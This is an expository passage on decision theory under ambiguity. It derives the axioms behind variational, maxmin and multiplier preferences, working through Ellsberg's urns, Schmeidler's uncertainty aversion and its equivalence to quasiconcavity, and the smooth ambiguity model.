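# The axioms behind variational and multiplier preferences: what uncertainty aversion, quasiconcavity and certainty independence say about choice

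## Acts, mixtures and the choices expected utility cannot explain

Decision theory studies how people choose, or ought to choose, among options whose results depend on facts they do not know. Its standard criterion is expected utility: assign one probability to each way the world might be, and take the option with the highest average utility. Variational preferences are a broader family of criteria, built for ambiguity, which is uncertainty for which the decision maker has no single trusted probability distribution. She considers every distribution p, computes the expected utility of an option f under p, adds a cost c(p), and values the option at the lowest total she finds:

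V(f) = min over p of { expected utility of f under p + c(p) }

The penalty is low for distributions she takes seriously and high for far-fetched ones. Far-fetched distributions are therefore unlikely to attain the minimum, so they have little influence on what she chooses.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) introduced this family in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. It includes two older criteria. If the cost is zero on some closed convex set of distributions and infinite everywhere else, the criterion is the lowest expected utility over that set, which is the maxmin expected utility that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. If c(p) instead equals θ times the relative entropy of p, a measure of how far p lies from a reference distribution q, the result is multiplier preferences. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas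 Sargent formulated these in 2001 for people who doubt their own model of the economy. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets q as the decision maker's best guess and θ as a measure of how much she trusts it. At θ = ∞ she trusts it completely and maximizes expected utility under q.

An observer can see what a person chooses, but not whether she takes a minimum over distributions. An axiom is a condition on her choices, requiring that if she ranks one pair of options a certain way, she must also rank some other pair a certain way. A representation theorem proves that a list of axioms holds exactly when some formula of a given form, such as that minimum, reproduces all her rankings.

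### States, acts and mixtures

The setting for these theorems goes back to a 1963 paper by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. It starts from a set S of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. The decision maker has to choose before she learns which one. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow. A consequence is a lottery, which is a list of prizes with known probabilities. A sure prize counts as a lottery. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state.

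*About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) recounts Anscombe and Aumann's metaphor for an act. A horse race with no objective odds determines which lottery the decision maker holds, and a roulette wheel with known odds then determines her prize. A constant act gives the same lottery whichever horse wins, so she can ignore the race. Decision theorists use one letter, say x, for both a lottery and the constant act that yields it.

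The wheel makes it possible to mix acts. The mixture αf + (1−α)g is the act that gives, in each state, the lottery over the two acts' consequences in that state with weights α and 1−α. Suppose f pays $100 if it rains and g pays $60 if it stays dry. Their half-and-half mixture looks like this:

| Act | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $60 |
| ½f + ½g | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $60, otherwise $0 |

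Note that the mixture does not pay $50 when it rains. Mixing blends chances and leaves the dollar amounts alone.

Anscombe and Aumann also used the wheel to measure belief. An act that pays the best prize in one state and the worst prize in all others is a bet on that state. The decision maker's subjective probability for the state is the known chance of the best prize that she finds as attractive as the bet. If a bet on rain is worth as much to her as a 30% chance of the same money on the wheel, her probability of rain is 0.3. Anscombe and Aumann's original version also included lotteries whose prizes were acts, and an axiom that she does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Peter Fishburn simplified the setting in 1970 by ranking acts directly, and almost all later papers follow him but keep the older names.

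### The basic axioms

The notation f ≽ g means that the decision maker finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means that she strictly prefers f, and f ∼ g means that she is indifferent.

Weak order requires her ranking to be complete, so that for any two acts she finds one at least as good as the other, and transitive, so that f ≽ g and g ≽ h imply f ≽ h. Completeness is the more demanding requirement when she knows little about the odds, because she must rank the acts even though she may feel that she has no ranking to report.

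Monotonicity holds if f ≽ g whenever f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s. The decision maker never prefers an act to one that does at least as well in every state. The axiom seems hard to dispute, but it assumes that she judges a lottery by the same standard in every state. An umbrella cannot be a better prize when it rains than when it is dry, unless the modeler includes the weather in the description of the prize.

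Mixture continuity concerns two sets of weights α: those at which αf + (1−α)g is at least as good as a third act h, and those at which h is at least as good as the mixture. Both sets must be closed, meaning that they contain their limit points. This rules out sudden jumps in her ranking. Someone who would take a free $10, but would refuse it if it came with any risk of death, however small, violates the axiom. Nondegeneracy requires only that she strictly prefer some act to some other. Without it, she could be indifferent among all acts, and we could learn nothing from her choices.

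Independence does most of the work in expected utility theory. It requires that, for all acts f, g and h and every weight α strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≽ g implies αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h.

The usual argument for the independence axiom is that both mixtures contain the same share of h, so their ranking should depend only on how f and g compare. Risk independence is the same axiom restricted to constant acts, where it amounts to the condition John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for choices among lotteries with known odds.

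Ambiguity accounts for the difference between these two axioms. When all three acts are constant, each does equally well in every state, so h cannot offset f's results in particular states. If the acts vary with the state, h may do well exactly where f does badly, and it is much less obvious that mixing both f and g with h leaves their ranking unchanged.

With full independence the theory closes up. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, give a compact statement of Anscombe and Aumann's theorem: weak order, monotonicity, mixture continuity, nondegeneracy and independence all hold if and only if there are a nonconstant affine utility function u and a probability distribution p such that

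V(f) = Σ p(s) u(f(s)), summing over the states s,

ranks all acts as the decision maker does. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) "Affine" means that u(αx + (1−α)y) = αu(x) + (1−α)u(y), so the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Her choices determine p uniquely. They determine u up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

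### Ellsberg's two urns

The best-known evidence against this theorem as a description of behavior is a thought experiment from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a proportion the subject does not know; there could be anywhere from 0 to 100 red ones. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. A bet on a color pays $100 if a ball of that color comes out of the named urn, and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg put four questions:

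1. Betting on urn I, do you prefer red or black?
2. Betting on urn II, do you prefer red or black?
3. Betting on red, do you prefer urn I or urn II?
4. Betting on black, do you prefer urn I or urn II?

Most people had no preference in the first two cases and chose urn II in the other two.

No probability fits the subject's answers to both question 3 and question 4. Let r be her probability of drawing red from urn I, and set u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0, since the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. The expected utility of betting on red is r with urn I and ½ with urn II, so her answer to question 3 requires r < ½. For black, the expected utilities are 1−r and ½, so her answer to question 4 requires 1−r < ½, which means r > ½.

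Risk aversion cannot reconcile these choices with expected utility, because every bet has the same two prizes and so the curvature of u does not affect how the bets are ranked. Suspicion cannot explain them either. A subject who thinks the experimenter has filled urn I with black balls has a good reason to avoid betting on red there, but she should then be eager to bet on black. The Anscombe–Aumann method of measuring her probabilities against a wheel also fails. If she values each bet on urn I as much as a 40% chance of $100 on the wheel, her "probabilities" of red and black add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

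It is possible to say exactly which axiom is in trouble. Let the two states be the color of the ball from urn I, with f the bet on red and g the bet on black. Mix them half and half. If the ball is red, the mixture gives an even chance of $100, and if the ball is black it gives an even chance of $100 as well. The mixture is therefore a constant act, and it is the same lottery as a bet on urn II. Since f ∼ g, independence allows us to mix each of them equally with g, which yields ½f + ½g ∼ ½g + ½g = g. So a bet on urn II should be exactly as good as a bet on black from urn I, and the typical subject strictly prefers urn II. Here g pays in precisely the state where f does not, so it does not cancel. (Uncertainty aversion, the axiom that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either, leaves room for this preference.)

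Ellsberg reported informal answers to hypothetical questions, but he also pointed to an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results, and Strzalecki lists several later experiments in which people treat known and unknown odds differently. The answers were never unanimous. A small minority preferred urn I for both colors, which also contradicts expected utility, and some people, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms or said they would. Ellsberg was impressed by how many sophisticated people kept their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms. By his account, one of them was Leonard Savage, who had formulated the axioms.

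The pattern does not seem to require ignorance in the strict sense either. When subjects first drew a small sample from urn I and found equal numbers of red and black balls, they became less reluctant to bet on it, but the pattern remained. Ellsberg attributed the effect to the amount, type, reliability and consistency of a person's information about likelihoods. Two people can both judge red and black equally likely and still differ in how much they would rely on that judgment.

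### From choices to u and I

The two-urn problem doesn't challenge the way people handle known odds, so a natural response is to give up full independence and keep risk independence. Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues (2011) prove in *Rational preferences under ambiguity* that the remaining axioms are enough for a useful representation. They use a slightly different continuity axiom, but the argument is easiest to follow with mixture continuity.

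Constant acts are lotteries, and on them weak order, continuity and risk independence are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. These conditions imply that an affine utility function u represents preferences over constant acts.

For any act f, some constant act is exactly as good. An act has finitely many possible consequences, so one of them, x₁, is best and one, x₀, is worst. By monotonicity, f is at least as good as x₀ and no better than x₁. The weights α in [0, 1] at which the mixture αx₁ + (1−α)x₀ is at least as good as f form a closed set containing 1, and those at which f is at least as good as the mixture form a closed set containing 0. By completeness, every weight belongs to at least one of these sets, and two nonempty closed sets cannot cover an interval without overlapping. At any weight in the overlap, the mixture is exactly as good as f. We call this mixture x_f, the certainty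 equivalent of f. It may be a lottery, and is "certain" only in that it does not depend on the state.

Now write down the utility profile of f, the list of utilities it yields, one for each state. The certainty equivalent functional I assigns to this profile the number u(x_f). There is one thing to check, since different acts can share a profile. If f and g have the same profile, then f(s) ∼ g(s) in every state, monotonicity gives f ∼ g, and their certainty equivalents have the same utility. So I is well defined, and

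f ≽ g if and only if I(u(f)) ≥ I(u(g)).

Monotonicity of preference also means that raising utility in some states never lowers I. A profile that equals k in every state has the value k. The function I is continuous, so small changes in a profile do not make its value jump. The basic axioms do not restrict the shape of I any further.

Because u is affine, the utility of αf + (1−α)g in each state is α times the utility of f plus 1−α times the utility of g. Mixing two acts therefore averages their utility profiles, so any further axiom about how a person ranks mixtures becomes a property of I.

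Full independence shows how the translation works. Let f and g have profiles a and b. Independence allows us to replace f by x_f inside the mixture αf + (1−α)g, and then g by x_g, without changing how good the mixture is. Hence

I(αa + (1−α)b) = αI(a) + (1−α)I(b).

If a functional with this property is also monotone and equals k on the profile that is constant at k, it must be a weighted average of utilities across states, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Those weights are the probabilities p(s), and Anscombe and Aumann's theorem follows.

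In the same notation, the two bets on urn I have the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a bet on urn II has the profile (½, ½). Ellsberg's subjects value the first two equally and the third more highly. No weighted average can produce this ranking, but other functionals can. For example, let I be the lower of two expected utilities, one computed with a 40% chance of red and the other with a 60% chance. Each bet on urn I then has the value 0.4, and a bet on urn II has the value 0.5. This I is monotone and continuous and assigns the value k to the constant profile (k, k), so a person who chooses by it violates full independence but satisfies the other basic axioms.

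The pair also separates two kinds of caution. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2017), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Aversion*, trace the decomposition to Schmeidler and read u as the person's attitude to risk and I as her attitude to ambiguity. Suppose that the utility of money is its square root, so that $100 has utility 10, and keep the I just described. A bet on urn II has an expected payoff of $50, but its expected utility is 5, which makes it worth a sure $25. The $25 difference is due to the curvature of u. A bet on urn I has the value 4 and is worth only $16, which is $9 less because the odds are unknown. The values 4 and 5 that I returns are amounts of utility. Expressing an attitude to ambiguity in dollars requires converting them back through u, and a property that holds in utility need not hold in dollars.

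## Uncertainty aversion as a preference for mixing

Ellsberg's typical subject is indifferent between betting on red and on black from the unknown urn, but she strictly prefers an even mixture of the two bets. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, turned this preference into a general axiom. Uncertainty aversion requires that, for all acts f and g and every weight α strictly between 0 and 1,

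f ∼ g implies αf + (1−α)g ≽ f.

Full independence would make the mixture as good as f. Schmeidler's axiom lets the decision maker rank it higher than f, but not lower. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, quotes Schmeidler's interpretation: "substituting objective mixing for subjective mixing makes the decision-maker better off." Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, interprets the axiom to mean that hedging never leaves the decision maker worse off.

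### How a mixture hedges

The person in the earlier example considers every chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 and values an act at its lowest expected utility. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Expected utility changes linearly with the chance of red, so it is always lowest at 0.4 or 0.6.

| Act | Expected utility if the chance of red is 0.4 | Expected utility if it is 0.6 | Value |
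|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bet on black | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mixture, ¼ red and ¾ black | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mixture, ½ red and ½ black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bet on red does worst when the chance of red is lowest, and the bet on black does worst when it is highest. In a mixture, the same chance of red applies to both bets, so a change that lowers the expected utility of one raises that of the other. With equal weights, these effects cancel. If r is the chance of red, the mixture has expected utility ½r + ½(1−r) = ½ for every r.

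Not every mixture hedges. Suppose she mixes the bet on red half and half with a constant act of utility 0.4, which she finds as good as the bet. The mixture has utility 0.7 if the ball is red and 0.2 if it is black, so its lowest expected utility is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. She finds the mixture exactly as good as the two acts, which the axiom permits because it requires only that the mixture be no worse.

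Mixing the bets with the wheel separates aversion to ambiguity from risk aversion. A gambler could also escape the ambiguity by splitting her stake, so that she receives $50 whichever color comes up, but that would appeal to anyone who is risk averse, even someone with no aversion to ambiguity. Mixing with the wheel leaves the prizes unchanged, so someone who gives red a probability of ½ is indifferent between the bet and the mixture. The order also matters, because a coin tossed before the draw, instead of after it, would leave the gambler holding one of the original bets.

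### Why the axiom is equivalent to quasiconcavity

The upper contour set of an act h contains every act that is at least as good as h. Given the basic axioms and risk independence, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The decision maker satisfies uncertainty aversion.
2. Every upper contour set is convex: if f ≽ h and g ≽ h, then αf + (1−α)g ≽ h.
3. The certainty equivalent functional I is quasiconcave: for all utility profiles a and b, I(αa + (1−α)b) ≥ min{I(a), I(b)}.

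Convexity implies the axiom. If f ∼ g, both acts belong to the upper contour set of f, so their mixtures do too, which means that αf + (1−α)g ≽ f.

The other direction takes more work, because the axiom applies only to acts that are equally good. Let f and g both be at least as good as h, and name them so that f ≽ g. We need to show only that the mixture m = αf + (1−α)g is at least as good as g, since transitivity then gives m ≽ h. If f ∼ g, this follows directly from the axiom. If f ≻ g, suppose that m is worse than g, and let the weight on f rise from α to 1. The mixture starts out worse than g and ends up better than g. By mixture continuity it must pass through some act k = βf + (1−β)g, with β between α and 1, that is exactly as good as g. But m is itself a mixture of k and g:

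m = (α/β)k + (1 − α/β)g.

Since k ∼ g, uncertainty aversion requires m ≽ g, which contradicts the supposition.

Conditions 2 and 3 differ only in notation, because mixing acts averages their profiles. If f and g have profiles a and b with I(a) ≥ I(b), then convexity of the upper contour set of g gives I(αa + (1−α)b) ≥ I(b) = min{I(a), I(b)}, as quasiconcavity requires. Conversely, if I is quasiconcave and f and g both have values at least as high as h's, then every mixture of them does too.

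With two states, we can draw this on a graph with utility if red on one axis and utility if black on the other. The indifference curves bend toward the origin, like those of a consumer who prefers a balanced diet to either food alone. For the person in the table above, the curve through the two bets runs in straight lines from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.4) and then to (0, 1). The even mixture (0.5, 0.5) lies above it. In *Uncertainty averse preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011) study the entire class of complete, transitive and monotone preferences with convex upper contour sets, which includes variational preferences as a special case.

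### Quasiconcavity and concavity

A function I is concave if I(αa + (1−α)b) ≥ αI(a) + (1−α)I(b). Concavity implies quasiconcavity, since the average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. The converse is false because quasiconcavity depends only on which values are larger, while concavity also depends on how far apart they are. Applying a strictly increasing function to all the values therefore preserves the ranking and quasiconcavity, but may destroy concavity.

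For example, let red and black be equally likely, and let φ(t) = t for t ≤ 1 and φ(t) = 1 + (t−1)/2 for t > 1. The function J(a₁, a₂) = ½φ(a₁) + ½φ(a₂) ranks profiles and is concave because φ is. Since I must assign the value k to a profile constant at k, we get I by applying the inverse of φ to J.

| Profile | J | I |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 1.5 | 2 |

The profile (0, 3) is the even mixture of the other two. Its J value equals the average of theirs, but its I value of 1 is below their average of 1.25. J and I represent the same choices, but only J is concave.

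The concavity of I is still meaningful because constant profiles fix the scale of I. On that scale, concavity requires that a mixture of two acts be at least as good as the same mixture of their certainty equivalents. This is stronger than uncertainty aversion, and the person in the example violates it. Gilboa and Schmeidler obtain concavity by adding certainty independence, which makes I rise by exactly k when utility rises by k in every state. If I(a) exceeds I(b), they add a constant to b until the values match, apply uncertainty aversion, and then subtract the constant times b's weight in the mixture.

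### Seeking and neutral versions

Under the reverse axiom, uncertainty seeking, if f ∼ g, then f is at least as good as any mixture of the two. The same proof with the inequalities reversed shows that I is then quasiconvex, so a mixture never has a higher value than the better of the two acts. For example, someone might again take the chance of red to be between 0.4 and 0.6 but value each act at its highest expected utility. She would value each bet at 0.6 and their even mixture at 0.5, like the small minority of Ellsberg's respondents who preferred the unknown urn for both colors.

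Under uncertainty neutrality, a mixture of equally good acts is exactly as good as either. Expected utility has this property, but it is not always the only criterion that does. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the person's probability of red depends on how well off she is. The value of the profile (a₁, a₂) is the number k that solves

k = (0.4 + 0.2k)a₁ + (0.6 − 0.2k)a₂.

If two profiles both have the value k, both satisfy this equation, and so does every mixture of them, so she is neutral. She values the bets on red and black at 0.5 each, as if she thought them equally likely, but no single probability accounts for all her choices, because she gives red more weight at higher values of k. Her indifference curves are straight lines that are not parallel. If utility were unbounded above and below, such lines would cross, and a profile at the crossing would have two values, which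 is impossible, so neutrality would imply expected utility.

### Aversion relative to a benchmark

Schmeidler's axiom is simple to check, since a single pair of equally good acts can refute it. But checking it requires mixtures, and outside the laboratory we may see people bet on events but never choose among lotteries over bets. Epstein therefore defines uncertainty aversion without mixtures, following Menahem Yaari's 1969 treatment of risk aversion. Yaari called one person more risk averse than another if she takes a sure thing over a gamble whenever the other person does. A person is then risk averse if she is more risk averse than someone who cares only about expected value. To adapt this definition to ambiguity, one has to decide which acts are unambiguous and which people are neutral toward ambiguity.

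Epstein starts from a given list of unambiguous events and calls an act unambiguous if it depends only on those events. His neutral benchmarks are probabilistically sophisticated preferences, a notion due to Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. A person with such preferences assigns a probability to every event and judges an act only by the probabilities it gives to its outcomes. She need not maximize expected utility, and may value a known 50% chance of a prize at much less than half the prize. A decision maker is uncertainty averse in Epstein's sense if there is a benchmark such that she ranks an unambiguous act above another act whenever the benchmark does.

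Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, treat only constant acts as obviously unambiguous, and only expected utility as obviously neutral. In the Anscombe–Aumann setting their definition has a simple form. A decision maker is ambiguity averse if there is a probability distribution p with

I(a) ≤ Σ p(s)a(s) for every profile a.

If this failed for some profile, she would prefer that profile to a constant act with utility between the two numbers, but the benchmark would rank the constant act higher.

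The definitions conflict in some simple cases. One involves Ellsberg's other urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. The table gives two people's values for bets on one draw, with a win again worth 1. Ann's numbers are from Ghirardato and Marinacci, and Beth's are from Epstein.

| Winning colors | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8/24 | 2/24 |
| Blue | 7/24 | 4/24 |
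| Green | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Blue or green | 16/24 | 8/24 |
| Red or blue | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| Red or green | 12/24 | 12/24 |

Both use Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler introduced together with his axiom. It replaces probabilities with a capacity v, which assigns each event the value of a bet on it and need not be additive. An act that yields utility ½ on an event and 0 elsewhere is worth half as much as a bet on that event. Under this criterion, uncertainty aversion holds exactly when v is convex, meaning that v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B.

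Ann makes the choices that Ellsberg considered typical. She prefers a bet on red to one on blue, and a bet on blue or green to one on red or blue, so she chooses the known odds both times. If each color has probability ⅓, she never values a bet above its probability of winning, and she values it at exactly that probability when the odds are known. This makes her averse by both Epstein's definition and Ghirardato and Marinacci's, but she violates Schmeidler's axiom. An even mixture of the bets on red and blue gives a 50% chance of winning if the ball is red or blue. She values this at half of 12/24, or 6/24, which is less than she values either bet alone. The bet on red had known odds, and mixing it with the bet on blue made them unknown without hedging anything. Ghirardato and Marinacci conclude that Schmeidler's axiom contains more than ambiguity aversion.

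Beth's capacity is convex, so she satisfies Schmeidler's axiom, and Ghirardato and Marinacci also count her as averse. Yet she prefers betting on blue to betting on red, and betting on "red or blue" to betting on "blue or green", which looks like a taste for unknown odds. Epstein's definition excludes her if red and "blue or green" count as unambiguous events. Because she prefers "red or blue" to the unambiguous "blue or green", any suitable benchmark must consider "red or blue" more likely, and hence red more likely than green. The benchmark would then prefer the unambiguous bet on red to the bet on green. Beth would have to share that preference to meet the definition, and she does not.

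Ghirardato and Marinacci answer that Beth does not treat red as unambiguous, whatever the experimenter has told her. They show that an event is unambiguous for an averse person exactly when her values for the event and its complement sum to 1, and Beth's values for red and its complement sum to 10/24. They also prove that an averse person with Choquet expected utility who meets this condition for red can't have Beth's pattern of preferences.

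Ghirardato and Marinacci also give a counterexample. Someone who doesn't know the proportions of red and black balls in an urn values a bet on either color at ¼. They call her ambiguity averse, because expected utility with equal probabilities would value each bet at ½. If only constant acts count as unambiguous, she is neutral under Epstein's benchmarks, because she might assign both colors a probability of ½ and value any 50% chance, known or unknown, at ¼. Likewise, a person who values each bet at ¾ is neutral under Epstein's benchmarks and ambiguity loving under Ghirardato and Marinacci's.

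In such cases it seems odd to rule out ambiguity as an explanation. But Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition includes too much, since it counts every departure from expected utility as a response to ambiguity, even one caused by a dislike of known chances. They acknowledge this and suggest that some readers may prefer the name "chance aversion." Epstein can separate a dislike of ambiguity from a dislike of known chances if there are enough unambiguous events to show how the decision maker treats known odds. His definition takes the list of those events as given, although he would rather derive it from the decision maker's preferences.

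A roulette wheel settles this dispute by showing how the person values a known 50% chance. If she also values it at ¼, her attitude to chance explains her bets, and if she values it at ½, the unknown odds must be responsible. Risk independence implies that she values it at ½. Any benchmark that ranks the wheel's lotteries as she does must then be an expected utility preference, so the two definitions coincide when those lotteries serve as the unambiguous acts. Epstein objects only to reading a convex capacity as uncertainty aversion where nobody can observe choices among mixtures, not to Schmeidler's axiom in this setting. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) offers one way around the problem by constructing "subjective mixtures" from preferences alone, with the same algebra as mixtures made by a wheel.

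Even with a wheel, Schmeidler's axiom does not guarantee that a benchmark exists. The person whose probability of red varies with k satisfies the axiom but has no benchmark. She values the profile (1, 0.5) at about 0.78, which requires a benchmark probability of red of at least 0.55, and (0, 0.5) at about 0.27, which requires one below 0.46.

Variational preferences are uncertainty averse in both senses. For each distribution p, expected utility plus c(p) is a linear function of the utility profile plus a constant. A minimum of such functions is concave, so the preferences satisfy the uncertainty aversion axiom. The minimum of c is zero, since a constant act must be worth its own utility. If c(p) = 0, the decision maker values each act at no more than its expected utility under p, so p is a benchmark in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense. They prove that with maxmin expected utility, the benchmark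 distributions are exactly the set over which she takes the minimum.

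## What uncertainty aversion implies without further independence

Uncertainty aversion makes the certainty equivalent functional I quasiconcave. In *Uncertainty averse preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that quasiconcavity is enough to write I as a minimum over probability distributions. They assume no independence for acts whose results depend on the state and need risk independence only to obtain the utility function u.

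Cerreia-Vioglio states the theorem for a decision maker whose utility has no upper or lower bound. She satisfies the basic axioms, risk independence and uncertainty aversion if and only if there are an affine utility function u and a function G, meeting the conditions below, such that

V(f) = min over p of G(expected utility of f under p, p)

ranks all acts as she does. The function G takes an expected utility t, together with the distribution p used to compute it, and adjusts it to a new level of utility, which may be infinite. With variational preferences G(t, p) = t + c(p), so the adjustment for a given distribution is the same for good acts and bad ones. In general it can depend on t.

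G has to meet four conditions:

- G is increasing in t. If an act's expected utility under p rises, the adjusted level does not fall. This makes her preferences monotone.
- For every t, the minimum of G(t, p) over p equals t. A constant act with utility t has expected utility t under every distribution, so this condition gives it the value t. It also means that G(t, p) is never below t.
- G is lower semicontinuous. For every number k, the pairs (t, p) with G(t, p) ≤ k form a closed set, which ensures that some distribution attains the minimum.
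- G is quasiconvex. Those same pairs form a convex set. For a fixed t, if the adjusted levels for p and q are both at most k, so is the level for any average of p and q.

There is also a technical requirement, linear continuity, which keeps V from jumping when an act's utilities change slightly.

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. For each p, G(expected utility under p, p) is an increasing function of a weighted average of utilities, so it is quasiconcave in the utility profile. A minimum of quasiconcave functions is quasiconcave, so the formula implies uncertainty aversion.

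### Constructing G from I

For the other direction we have to find G. Fix p and t, and consider every utility profile b whose expected utility under p is at most t. Then G(t, p) is the highest value that I assigns to any of them:

G(t, p) = sup { I(b) : Σ p(s)b(s) ≤ t }

(The supremum, or sup, is the least upper bound.) Consumer theory uses the same construction to define the highest utility a consumer can reach with a given income at given prices (Martínez-Legaz and Quah, 2006, *A contribution to duality theory, applied to the measurement of risk aversion*). In choice under uncertainty, the "goods" are utility in each state, the prices are probabilities, and the income is t.

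Let a be any profile. For each p, a is itself one of the profiles whose expected utility under p is at most that of a, so G(expected utility of a under p, p) is at least I(a). The minimum over p is therefore at least I(a), and we need only find one p for which this value of G equals I(a).

Take the set of all profiles with a value strictly above I(a). It is convex because I is quasiconcave, it is open because I is continuous, and it does not contain a. The separating hyperplane theorem then provides weights w(s), not all zero, such that

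Σ w(s)b(s) > Σ w(s)a(s) for every b in the set.

No weight can be negative, because monotonicity keeps b in the set when its utility rises in any state, and a large enough rise in a state with a negative weight would violate the inequality. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a probability distribution p under which every profile better than a has higher expected utility than a. So no profile with expected utility at or below a's is better than a, and G equals I(a) at this p.

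Concave functions have a standard duality based on conjugate functions. *Dual representations of quasiconvex compositions* (2021) credits Penot and Volle with a suitable replacement for quasiconvex functions.

The formula for G also shows why it is quasiconvex. Suppose b has expected utility above t under p and above t′ under p′. Then its expected utility under an average of p and p′ exceeds the corresponding average of t and t′. So any profile that fits the averaged budget fits at least one of the original budgets, and its value is at most the larger of G(t, p) and G(t′, p′). *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) attributes both the minimum and the quasiconvexity of G to the convexity of preferences, but this argument for quasiconvexity does not use uncertainty aversion. The minimum does require it. For example, suppose someone values each act at its highest expected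 utility as the chance of red varies from 0.4 to 0.6. If the chance of red is ½, the profile (K, −K) has expected utility 0, yet she values it at 0.2K, which grows without bound as K does. G is therefore infinite at ½, and similar profiles make it infinite at every other distribution, so minimizing G cannot recover her preferences.

### Translation invariance gives a cost function

Suppose now that I is translation invariant, so adding k to utility in every state raises I by exactly k. Any profile b with expected utility at most t under p has the form d + t, where d has expected utility at most 0. Since I(d + t) = I(d) + t,

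G(t, p) = t + sup { I(d) : Σ p(s)d(s) ≤ 0 } = t + c(p).

The cost c(p) is just G(0, p). It is nonnegative, and its minimum over p is zero. It is also convex. To see this, take p and q with finite costs and choose t = k − c(p) and t′ = k − c(q), so that G equals k at both pairs. By quasiconvexity, G is at most k at their average, which rearranges to

c(αp + (1−α)q) ≤ αc(p) + (1−α)c(q).

Weak certainty independence is the axiom that makes I translation invariant, and adding it yields variational preferences.

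For example, consider the person who values each act at its lowest expected utility as the chance of red varies from 0.4 to 0.6. If p is in that range, a profile with expected utility 0 under p cannot have a positive value, so c(p) = 0. If the chance of red is 0.3, the profile (7K, −3K) has expected utility 0, but she values it at K, because its expected utility is K at 0.4 and 3K at 0.6. Since K can be arbitrarily large, c(0.3) is infinite.

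### Why uniqueness needs unbounded utility

We could choose profiles with arbitrarily large K only because utility was unbounded. The unboundedness axiom requires that, for any two consequences with x ≻ y, there is a consequence z so good that an even chance of z or y is at least as good as x, and a consequence z′ so bad that y is at least as good as an even chance of x or z′. Under this axiom, G is unique once we fix the zero and unit of u.

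When utility is bounded, several different G's can fit the same choices. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, let r be the chance of red, and let the penalty be |r − ½|. Moving r away from ½ lowers expected utility by at most the distance moved and raises the penalty by exactly that distance. So r = ½ always minimizes the sum of the two, and the person chooses like an expected utility maximizer with even odds. Doubling the penalty to 2|r − ½| changes G but none of her choices. With larger stakes, her choices would reveal the difference, because the profile (0, 3) has the value 0.5 with the first penalty and 1 with the second, compared with an expected utility of 1.5 at even odds.

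Because G is unique, we can use it as an index of uncertainty aversion. If two people share u and one has a lower G, she values every act no more highly than the other does. She therefore chooses a constant act over an uncertain one whenever the other person would.

Cerreia-Vioglio offers one account of why someone would have a particular G, which the theorem does not explain. It starts from an incomplete ranking that contains only the comparisons the decision maker is sure of. She is sure that f is at least as good as g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in a set C. A second, complete ranking describes what she does when she has to choose, and it never reverses a judgment she was sure of. A condition called weak caution also links the two rankings. For each constant act x, there is a constant act y such that she will not choose any act f over y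 unless she is sure that f is at least as good as x. Under these conditions, G is finite exactly on C. Gilboa and coauthors had earlier required y to be x, which forces her to use maxmin expected utility.

### The smooth ambiguity model

An important case in which the adjustment can depend on t is the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The decision maker has a list of distributions π that might be correct, and a subjective probability μ over the list. She computes an act's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and takes the average:

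V(f) = Σ μ(π) φ(expected utility of f under π)

If φ is linear, she maximizes expected utility under the average of the distributions. If φ is concave, she dislikes not knowing which expected utility is right, much as a risk-averse person dislikes spread in her income.

Suppose the chance of red is either 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability ½ under μ, and φ is the natural logarithm. The certainty equivalent functional is then the geometric mean of the two expected utilities. A bet on red that pays utility 1 is worth √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and so is a bet on black. Their even mixture has expected utility 0.5 in both cases, so it is worth 0.5 and is preferred to either bet, as in Ellsberg's pattern.

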